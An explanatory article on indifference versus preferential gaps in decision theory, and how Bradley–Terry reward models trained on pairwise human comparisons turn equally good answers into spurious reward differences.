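# Indifference and exact ties in learned preference and reward models

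## What is indifference, and how does a utility function record it?

Indifference means valuing two outcomes exactly equally. Someone who values an evening at a restaurant exactly as much as one at the cinema is indifferent between them. This is different from slightly preferring the restaurant or having no idea how to compare the two. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices, represents preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes and equal numbers to outcomes between which the agent is indifferent. Indifference became a practical subject when AI developers began training language models on human comparisons of their answers. The reward models that learn from these comparisons also assign numbers to outcomes, but they almost never assign two outcomes the same number.

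### Ranking outcomes, with ties

The usual starting point is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that an agent considers A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B, when both hold. If neither holds, the agent does not rank the pair.

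Completeness requires that for any A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A relation that satisfies both axioms is a weak order, where "weak" means only that it allows ties.

In a weak order, indifference is an equivalence relation, meaning it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. It is reflexive because completeness, applied to A and itself, gives A ≽ A and hence A ~ A. It is symmetric because the definition treats A and B alike. For transitivity, suppose A ~ B and B ~ C. Then A ≽ B ≽ C gives A ≽ C, and C ≽ B ≽ A gives C ≽ A, so A ~ C. Each outcome therefore belongs to exactly one indifference class, and it ties with everything in that class and nothing outside it.

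The classes are strictly ordered. Suppose A ≻ B, and take any A′ tied with A and any B′ tied with B. Then A′ ≽ A ≽ B ≽ B′, so A′ ≽ B′. If also B′ ≽ A′, then B ≽ B′ ≽ A′ ≽ A would give B ≽ A, which contradicts A ≻ B. So A′ ≻ B′, whichever members of the two classes we compare.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, reaches the same structure by taking strict preference as basic and defining indifference as its absence. He points out that strict preference can be absent because the agent feels no difference between the options, is unsure, or finds them incomparable. The agent values the options equally only in the first case. Completeness rules out the other two, so many philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

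The money pump is a well-known argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. The agent starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays to get A back. It now has what it started with and less money. The argument assumes that an agent will always accept a swap for something at least as good. This need not hold when the first two swaps are between ties, because an indifferent agent has no reason to accept or refuse them.

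Indifference is also hard to detect from behaviour. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, may choose any of the top acts when they tie. An agent who goes to the restaurant instead of the cinema may prefer it or may have picked it arbitrarily, so a single choice can't distinguish preference from indifference. Learning about ties from choices requires asking a different question or observing more than one choice.

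### What the numbers preserve

A utility function u represents a weak order ≽ when u(A) ≥ u(B) holds exactly if A ≽ B does. Indifference therefore corresponds to equal utility, since A ~ B means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A, which holds exactly when u(A) = u(B). On a finite set, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. One such function numbers the indifference classes from worst to best and assigns each outcome the number of its class. Any other numbers in the same order would also work. This kind of utility function is called ordinal. The order and equality of its values represent preference and indifference, but the sizes of the gaps between them have no meaning.

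Suppose an agent is choosing between four ways to spend an evening. It likes a concert best and laundry least, with a restaurant and a film tied in between. The table shows one utility function for these preferences and five ways of changing its numbers.

| Numbers assigned | Concert | Restaurant | Film | Laundry | Preferences they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | the original ones |
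| 2u + 3 | 23 | 15 | 15 | 3 | the same, including those over lotteries |
| u² | 100 | 36 | 36 | 0 | the same over the four outcomes, but not over lotteries |
| u, capped at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | the concert ties with the restaurant and the film |
| −u | −10 | −6 | −6 | 0 | the whole order is reversed |
| u, plus 0.01 for the film alone | 10 | 6 | 6.01 | 0 | the film beats the restaurant |

Rescaling, squaring, capping and even reversing the sign all keep the tie between the restaurant and the film, because each is a function of u alone and so gives equal outputs for equal inputs. But capping also creates a new tie, so a transformation that preserves all the preferences must be strictly increasing over the values in use. The extra 0.01 breaks the original tie because it changes the film's number for a reason unrelated to the film's utility.

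Any other amount would also have broken the tie. The concert leads the restaurant by 4, so it still ranks higher if each number is off by less than 2, but a tie remains only if the two errors are identical. This difference matters a good deal when the numbers are estimates.

Ordinal utility isn't enough to rank lotteries, as squaring the numbers shows. Suppose the agent can choose between the restaurant and a coin toss that gives it either the concert or the laundry. With the original numbers, the coin toss has an expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities) of 5, so the agent prefers the restaurant at 6. After squaring, the coin toss has an expected utility of 50 and the restaurant only 36, so the preference flips. If preferences over lotteries are to follow expected utility, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must matter, as well as their order.

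In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries can be represented by expected utility. Their theorem assumes that the preferences form a weak order, meaning they are complete and transitive, and that they satisfy two further axioms. Continuity requires that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over the better and worse outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Given all four axioms, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks every lottery. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that any other such function has the form au + b, with a greater than zero.

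Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful. The step from restaurant to concert is two thirds of the step from laundry to restaurant on both the original numbers (4 against 6) and the rescaled ones (8 against 12). Squaring the original numbers changes the ratio, since the steps become 64 and 36. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so an outcome has no absolute utility, and the theorem does not justify comparing one person's numbers with another's.

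### Measuring utility by indifference

Under the continuity axiom, for any outcome between the worst and the best, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Cardinal utility, in which the gaps between values are meaningful, gets its numbers from this indifference. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Since the agent values the sure outcome equally, its utility is also p.

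The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three holidays. An agent likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. On a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The agent with the free evening is indifferent between the restaurant and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of laundry. The same is true of the film, so the two measurements give the restaurant and the film the same utility.

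Health economists use the procedure with patients and call it the standard gamble. YHEC (2016), a health-economics consultancy, describes a respondent who compares living in a particular state of ill health with a gamble between full health and immediate death. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the respondent values both options equally. If that happens when the chance of survival is 75 per cent, the health state has a utility of 0.75, and ten years in it count as 7.5 years of full health.

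The method has the same weaknesses as the axioms. Some people say they would accept no chance of death for a small gain, so the interviewer would never find their point of indifference. The usual reply is that these people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. A preference for certainty, which YHEC also lists as a difficulty, is harder to dismiss. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the two preferences together violate independence. A respondent who favours certainty will demand a higher chance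 of survival before the gamble matches the sure option, and the measured utility will be too high.

The HTA Glossary's *standard gamble (SG)* entry describes the target as the probabilities at which a person will not prefer either option. Having no preference identifies a tie only if the person's preferences are complete. Someone who cannot compare the two options also prefers neither, possibly over a whole range of probabilities.

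### When a utility function exists

Every weak order on a finite or countable set (one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on) has a real-valued utility function. Fishburn proves more generally that a weak order has one whenever it has countably many indifference classes, however many outcomes each class contains. The construction assigns values to the classes one at a time, in any order. The first class gets 0. The m-th class gets m if it ranks above all the earlier ones and −m if it ranks below them all. Otherwise it gets a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) between the values of the earlier classes just above and just below it, which always exists.

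On larger sets the construction can fail, and the standard counterexample is an order with no ties. Someone might compare flats by safety first and consider size only when safety is exactly equal. If both qualities can take any real value, each flat is a point on the plane, and the preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. Two points tie only if both coordinates match, so they must be the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credit the economist Gerard Debreu with showing that no standard utility function represents this order.

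To prove this, suppose some real-valued u represented the preference. At each safety level x, a flat of size 1 is preferred to a flat of size 0, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and we can choose a rational number r(x) between them. If x is safer than y, even the small flat at x is preferred to the large one at y, so u(x, 0) is greater than u(y, 1), and therefore r(x) is greater than r(y). Every real number x would then have a different rational number r(x), which is impossible because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many rational ones.

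The order is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility function can represent it. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, replaced the single number with a list of numbers and compared the lists lexicographically. For the plane, Rizza gives simple utility functions whose values are not real numbers.

Every weak order over a language model's possible responses still has a real-valued utility function, whatever ties it contains, because there are only countably many such responses. Each is a finite string of tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds sentences, drawn from a finite vocabulary.

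### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers of language models try to learn such a function from data. They show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many of these pairwise comparisons they fit a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a score, usually a real number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the common method, which assumes that annotators' choices follow an underlying utility and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. The developers then train a policy to produce responses that score well. A policy is the rule or model that chooses actions or produces responses; in a chatbot it is the language model itself.

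A reward model has the form of a utility function and shares some of its properties. Its zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt. Its scores also imply transitive preferences, even when the annotators' judgments are not transitive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a cycle of three responses, each of which beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. Score differences around any cycle sum to zero, but matching these judgments would require three positive differences, so no assignment of scores fits them all.

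Reward models and utility functions differ in how their numbers arise. Someone who writes down a utility function can deliberately give two outcomes the same number. A reward model computes every score from one shared set of parameters, so training on any comparison can change the scores of responses that no annotator has compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes cases in which this sharing leads the learned reward to reverse a preference that every annotator holds. A tie is easier to lose than a unanimous preference because it requires two separately computed scores to be exactly equal. The countability result guarantees only that scores that preserve ties exist. Whether training finds them depends on what annotators may answer when neither response is better, and on how the training method uses that answer.

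## Is a lack of preference always a tie?

As Fishburn pointed out, an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. It may have no view about how they compare, or one may be better by too little for the agent to notice. Giving both options the same utility would then be a mistake. The difference can affect whether a small bonus would settle the choice and whether a series of swaps could leave the agent worse off.

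### The small-improvement test

An agent has a preferential gap between A and B if it considers neither at least as good as the other. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), an essay on whether advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility, distinguishes gaps from ties by slightly improving or worsening one option. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent prefers that pot, and if we instead take a dollar away, it prefers the other, so it was indifferent between the original pots.

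Suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and the agent's own long-lost wedding album. It likes money, so it prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Yet it may have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls the egg with a dollar a sweetening of the egg, meaning an option that is just like the original except that it is certainly superior in some respect the agent cares about. A souring is just like the original except that it is certainly inferior in some such respect.

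The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A) but does not rank the album (B) against either. If A and B were tied and the agent's preferences were transitive, any sweetening of A, however small, would break the tie, so the agent would have to prefer A+ to B.

If a sweetening fails to create a preference, there was a gap. If it succeeds, there may have been either a tie or a gap, because a gap need only withstand some sweetenings. For example, an extra dollar might create a preference where an extra cent would not. Proving indifference would therefore require showing that every possible sweetening and souring creates a preference. Gaps also differ in width. Most people would take the egg if it came with enough money, but the definition of a gap doesn't require that any amount be enough.

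No single real-valued function can represent these preferences. Suppose u did, so that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). The agent has no preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B). It also has no preference between A+ and B, so u(A+) = u(B). So u(A+) = u(A), but the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A). *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences, uses pizza toppings to make the same objection to treating "no preference" as equal utility.

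A single function can still respect the agent's one strict preference if it is allowed to add others. It could give the egg (A) and the album (B) 5 each and the egg with a dollar (A+) 6. This places A+ above A, but it also places A+ above B, which the agent does not, and ties A with B. A reward model that gives each response one number also has to turn a gap into a ranking or a tie.

### Utility functions that must agree

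We can represent an agent's preferences, including gaps, with a set of utility functions, where A ≽ B holds exactly if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set. The agent is indifferent between A and B if every function gives them equal values. It strictly prefers A if every function gives A at least as high a value as B and at least one gives A a higher value. It has a gap if one function gives A a higher value and another gives B a higher value.

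Two functions are enough for the egg and the album. In the table, u₁ gives more weight to market value and u₂ gives more to sentiment, and both rise by one unit for each extra dollar.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Average of u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Egg and a dollar | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Album | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Album and a dollar | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Both functions give a higher score when a dollar is added, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and adding a dollar to either item doesn't change that. Adding eight dollars to the egg would be enough, since it would then score 18 and 10 and beat the album on both functions. If u₂ didn't depend on money, the agent would still prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, because u₁ would be higher and u₂ would be the same. But no amount of money added to the egg would then make the agent prefer it to the album.

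The same approach works for lotteries if we compare expected values. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, credits Robert Aumann and, later, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok with developing the version in which probabilities are known and only the utilities vary. Nau starts with standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, removes completeness, and shows that a convex set of functions combining probability and utility (one that contains every weighted average of its members) represents any preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. Restoring completeness shrinks the set to a single function.

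Adding the average in the last column to the set does not change the agent's preferences, because the average agrees with u₁ and u₂ whenever they agree with each other. Using the average alone would change those preferences a good deal. It would replace the gap between the album and the egg with a preference for the album of half a unit, which is slight enough that adding a dollar to the egg would reverse it.

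An agent might need more than one utility function for several reasons. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes people who consider several utility functions reasonable and reach no overall judgment when these conflict. Nau also mentions limited powers of discrimination, partial information about someone's preferences, and groups whose members disagree. If we only have partial information, the person may still have complete preferences, and the set of functions describes our uncertainty about them.

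### What choices across menus reveal

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can sometimes reveal a gap in an agent's preferences, even though a forced choice produces an answer whether or not the agent has a preference. Their idea is that two options are tied only if every third option compares the same way with both. The egg and the album fail this condition because the egg with a dollar beats the egg but not the album. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) apply the same idea to random choices in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*.

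Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly from different menus. It picks the egg over the album half the time, and it picks the egg with a dollar over the album half the time. But it always picks the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, and when offered all three, it picks either the egg with a dollar or the album. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an abstract version of this pattern to show that some random choices can't come from indifference. If the agent were indifferent in both pairs where its choice varies, it would also have to be indifferent between the egg and the egg with a dollar, but it always picks the egg with a dollar.

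These choices violate the standard weak axiom of revealed preference. That axiom says that if an agent has ever been willing to choose x when y was available, then whenever it is willing to choose y from a menu containing x, it must be willing to choose x too. The agent sometimes chooses the egg over the album and sometimes chooses the album from the menu of three, so it should sometimes choose the egg from that menu, but it never does. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that the agent must be willing to choose x from a menu only if it has been willing to choose x over every option it is willing to take from that menu. The agent never takes the egg over the egg with a dollar, so it satisfies the weaker axiom. It behaves like someone who rules out any option that another option beats and picks freely from the rest.

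The result of this method depends on which other options we observe. If the egg and the album were the only options, the method would call them tied because nothing could distinguish their standing. Eliaz and Ok require that options with the same standing count as indifferent, but *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that this requirement places no further restriction on choices alone. Calling a pair tied is therefore partly a convention, although choices can show that a pair is not tied.

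Ok and Tserenjigmid test for indifference using choice frequencies, but their test requires only that each option have some chance of being chosen. An agent that takes x over y 99 per cent of the time passes, although they think it more plausible that the agent prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. An agent that gives every option in every menu some chance always passes. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

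Another possible sign of a gap is a wish to postpone the decision. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, suggest that an agent who keeps both options open when it could choose now reveals that it can't compare them. But people sometimes dislike leaving a decision open. In their example, a man taking someone on a first date can't decide between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant. He could go to a cinema near both and decide later, but worrying about the decision would spoil the film, so he would rather choose either one in advance.

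Economists have begun to look for incomplete preferences in data on people's choices. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, uses a laboratory experiment on choices without risk to try to identify each person's strict preferences, indifference and indecision separately. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, develop tests for cases where the analyst sees only some of the options a person would be willing to choose, and use them to compare how well complete and incomplete preferences explain the data from three earlier experiments.

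### Trades that end in a worse option

*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) shows that one-shot choices cannot distinguish tied options from unranked ones, but sequences of trades can. An agent that takes the album over the egg has not acted against its preferences in either case.

Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. We offer it the album in exchange for both, and it accepts because it has no preference between the two options. We then offer it the egg alone for the album, and it accepts for the same reason. Neither trade went against its preferences, but it now has the egg without the dollar, which it likes strictly less than what it started with.

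Trades between tied options cannot do this. If the album were tied with the egg and a dollar, everything worse than the egg and a dollar would also be worse than the album, so the agent would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. If there is a gap instead, the agent may accept the album and then trade it for something it would have refused before. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler, 2025) uses this difference to define ties in practical terms. Two options are tied if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. Mandler argues that true indifference is very rare by this definition and that gaps are common.

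The agent can avoid the loss because nothing forces it to accept either trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up the egg and a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album.

More generally, Thornley argues that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades on offer and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C instead would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so everything available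 after turning down A would be worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A. If it did not foresee this, we can blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

Besides relying on memory, an agent can stick with the status quo when no option is better, as Mandler recommends in the *Introduction* to *Economics without Preferences* (2025). The agent would then refuse the first trade and keep the egg with a dollar. Mandler argues that attachment to the status quo, which behavioural economists often treat as irrational, protects people who lack a preference from trading their way to something worse.

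A common objection to the memory policy is that it replaces gaps with preferences. Once the agent has turned down the egg with a dollar, it always keeps the album when offered the egg, just as if it preferred the album. The policy leaves some of the gap, because an agent that starts with the album and has turned nothing down can still choose either. But the more options it turns down, the fewer it can still choose. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment of such policies, participants call this process trammelling. One commenter argues that if an agent's preferences become complete over time, the problem remains even if nobody can predict what they will be.

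This matters for AI because of a popular argument that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. Its proponents claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that cannot be represented this way will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available one. Thornley replies that no cited theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about such strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be made to accept a guaranteed loss, but they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes complete preferences.

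The remaining arguments rely on trades like those above. Gustafsson gives one for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If agents with gaps can protect themselves from such trades, all four arguments are much weaker. Whether the gaps would last also matters in practice to some researchers, who would like to design AI agents with preferential gaps.

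### Differences too small to notice

The agent with the egg and the album can easily see how they differ, but people can also lack a preference because they can't detect a difference. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) describes someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart, so he has no preference between them. If a lack of preference were transitive, he would have none between cup 0 and cup 400 either, but he clearly prefers cup 0.

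In Luce's theory, each option has a utility, but the agent notices only differences that are large enough. In the simplest version, the agent prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ, where δ is a fixed threshold called the just noticeable difference. The resulting preference structure is a semiorder. Luce also lets the just noticeable difference depend on the level of utility, since the same change may be easier to notice at some levels than at others. If δ = 0, the agent notices every difference, so a lack of preference is always a tie.

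Suppose three responses P, Q and R have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold is 1. P and Q differ by 0.6, so they count as equal, and so do Q and R. But P and R differ by 1.2, so R is better than P. The responses therefore can't be sorted into classes of equals. Q would have to share a class with both P and R, which would put P and R in the same class although R is better.

Unlike exact equality, "equal within a tolerance" therefore doesn't sort outcomes into classes. Any classes that separate cup 0 from cup 400 must also separate two neighbouring cups that the drinker can't tell apart. The tolerance can still be useful for comparing one pair at a time. The Rao–Kupper model, a statistical model of comparisons with ties, uses such a threshold.

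One way to recover classes is to define ties more strictly. Ok and Tserenjigmid count x and y as indifferent only if they are indistinguishable and every other option that is indistinguishable from one is also indistinguishable from the other. On this definition P and Q are not tied, because R is indistinguishable from Q but not from P. Ties defined this way are transitive, but there are few of them. Suppose the drinker notices any difference of more than a tenth of a cube. Cups 0 and 1 are then not tied, because cup 11 is indistinguishable from cup 1 but not from cup 0. A similar comparison works for every other pair, so no two of the 401 cups are tied.

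A sequence of trades can also harm the drinker. He might swap cup 0 for cup 1, cup 1 for cup 2, and so on up to cup 400, without noticing a change at any step. He would then pay to get cup 0 back. If he followed Thornley's policy and could still compare each new cup with cup 0, he would stop at cup 10, because cup 11 is noticeably sweeter than cup 0.

The scores 0, 0.6 and 1.2 form the same pattern as the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar. R beats P, and Q is unranked against both. The small-improvement test alone therefore can't distinguish a preferential gap from an unnoticed difference. Sweetening both options can help. Suppose that adding a dollar noticeably improves both the egg and the album. With a fixed threshold, the sweetened version of the higher-utility option beats the original by more than the threshold, so it must beat the other original by more than the threshold too.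 If the originals have equal utility, each sweetened version beats both. So if an agent prefers neither the egg with a dollar to the album nor the album with a dollar to the egg, no fixed threshold can describe its preferences.

The same argument covers a more general model, which Manzini and Mariotti take from Fishburn. In that model, x beats y when u(x) > u(y) + σ(y), where the threshold σ(y) can depend on y. To apply the argument, we compare the originals by u + σ instead of u.

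### Would full information leave only ties?

Readers of Thornley's essay disagreed about whether the gap between the egg and the album reflects anything more than ignorance. One objected that the extra dollar fails to settle the choice only because predictions of how much good either option would do are likely to be off by far more than a dollar. On this view, an agent with perfect information and no preference would be exactly indifferent, so adding a dollar to either option would make the agent prefer it.

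The reply was that people can lack a preference even when they know both options well. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with the chips to mint without. She knows how all three taste, so it isn't obvious what further information would make adding the chips settle her choice between mint and pistachio. Mandler similarly holds in the *Introduction* that even a well-informed person facing clear alternatives may have no best choice, because she may have no underlying true preference to discover.

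Uncertainty alone does not explain why the dollar makes no difference. Suppose an agent thinks the egg and the album are each equally likely to be worth 50 or 150 units to it, so both have an expected utility of 100. If a dollar is worth one unit, the egg with a dollar has an expected utility of 101, and an agent that maximises expected utility will take it. Someone who remains undecided must be unable to assign definite probabilities, unwilling to choose by expected utility, or unable to notice such a small difference in it. The objection is strongest as a claim that people cannot notice small differences in value.

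A fixed threshold can't support that claim if the agent stays undecided when we sweeten either side, but the threshold could depend on the pair. Seeing that an egg with a dollar is better than the same egg without one is much easier than comparing an egg with an album. Manzini and Mariotti allow for this by letting x beat y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + σ(x, y), where σ measures how vague the agent is about that comparison. Suppose the egg and the album each have a utility of 5, and their sweetened versions 6. If the vagueness is 0.5 between versions of the same item and 3 between an egg and an album, the agent will prefer the sweetened version of each item but won't rank either version of the egg against either version of the album.

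This representation fits any strict preferences on a countable set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The preferences we represented with u₁ and u₂ therefore also fit a single utility function that the agent sees unclearly. The agent's choices are the same under both descriptions, so we can't tell from them which one is true.

Another participant pointed out that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, and so as having complete preferences. This works because a rock never prefers anything. But the agent with the egg strictly prefers an extra dollar, so calling every lack of preference a tie would contradict its other preferences.

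How an agent's choices change as it learns more would be better evidence. If the gap comes from ignorance, more information should make the agent more sensitive to small improvements. If the ice-cream eater has tried all the flavours many times and the chocolate chips still don't settle her choice, a true gap becomes more plausible. An objector could still say that the eater knows how the flavours taste but not exactly how much she values each one. The objector would then be assuming that there is an exact amount to know, which defenders of gaps deny.

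## What does standard preference training do with two equally good answers?

Most preference datasets store each comparison as a prompt, a winning response and a losing one, so they cannot record a tie. When two responses are equally good, developers must either record one as the winner or leave the pair out. The usual method for fitting reward scores then assumes that every comparison had a winner.

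### A model of wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model is a popular choice for reward models. It makes the chance of winning depend only on the reward difference. If responses A and B to a prompt x have rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(d),

where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function. A reward difference of 3 gives A a 95 per cent chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a difference of 0 gives it exactly half.

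Developers fit the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded winners most probable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the loss for one comparison as −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, and average it over the dataset. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. It approaches zero as the winner's reward rises further above the loser's, and grows without limit as it falls further below.

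The Bradley–Terry model can assign two answers equal rewards, but it doesn't allow a comparison to end in a tie. The probability that A wins and the probability that B wins always add up to one. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explicitly give "no preference" a probability of zero in every model they consider. The Bradley–Terry model represents a perfectly indifferent judge as someone who picks each answer half the time. Extensions of the model add a tie as a third outcome with its own probability, but standard training doesn't use them.

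### A hundred coin flips

Suppose A and B are equally good, and 100 judges must each pick a winner, so each flips a fair coin. If A wins k times, the loss is lowest when A's predicted chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so the fitted reward difference is log(k/(100 − k)). This is zero only if k = 50, which has a chance of about 8 per cent. A 55–45 split gives a difference of 0.20, and a 60–40 split gives 0.41. The split will be at least as uneven as 55–45 more than a third of the time.

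For two equally good responses, the estimated reward difference has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 2/√n after n comparisons, or 0.2 after 100. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the difference, where p is A's chance of winning. Equal responses have p = 1/2, so n comparisons contribute n/4 units, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of this total.

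| Comparisons | Chance that the fitted difference is exactly 0 | Chance that one response wins every time | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | – |
| 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 24.6% | 0.2% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 8.0% | almost 0% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | almost 0% | 0.02 |

More comparisons bring the estimated reward difference between two equally good answers closer to zero but make it less likely to be exactly zero. Only an even split gives exactly zero, and as comparisons are added, more of the other splits become about as likely as an even one. An odd number of comparisons can't split evenly.

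If one response wins every time, the estimated reward gap has no finite value, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With a single comparison, the loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. The best fit is therefore an infinite lead for the winner, even if the two answers are equally good and the winner was chosen by a coin flip.

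Developers can prevent this with regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme values to the loss. If we add 0.05d², for example, the total is lowest when the winner of a single comparison has a lead, d, of about 1.6. The fitted model then predicts that the winner will beat an equally good response in 84 per cent of further comparisons. A larger penalty of the same form would shrink the lead but never remove it. At d = 0 the penalty has a slope of zero and the original loss has a slope of −1/2, so increasing d slightly always lowers the total.

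Allowing for careless judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on people's comparisons of video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. This limits the predicted chance of winning to 95 per cent, but training on a single vote still pushes the winner's reward as far above the loser's as possible.

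A neural network's scores for A and B also depend on all the other comparisons in the data, because the scores share parameters. This can help average out random choices. Suppose judges flip coins to choose between responses in 10,000 different pairs, each with one response that uses bullet points and one that doesn't. If the network learns a single bonus for bullet points, that bonus will have a standard error of only 0.02. But a network flexible enough to memorise individual pairs may fit each coin flip separately.

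Annotators who have no preference may not choose each response equally often. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses and gave them no option to call the two equally good. The second response was rated slightly better in 18.5 per cent of pairs and the first in 14.8 per cent. The second responses may have come more often from stronger models, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. If annotators' choices between equally good responses depend on a feature the reward model can detect, such as length, then collecting more votes makes the model's ranking of those responses more certain, even though the ranking has nothing to do with quality.

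### Why two scores are almost never equal

Even if the votes split evenly, a neural network would be unlikely to give the two responses exactly the same score. Suppose a simple reward model scores a response as w₁ times its number of examples plus w₂ times its length in hundreds of words. If one of two equally good responses has one more example and is 200 words longer, their scores are equal only if w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. The pairs of weights that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane of all possible pairs, and a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on that line.

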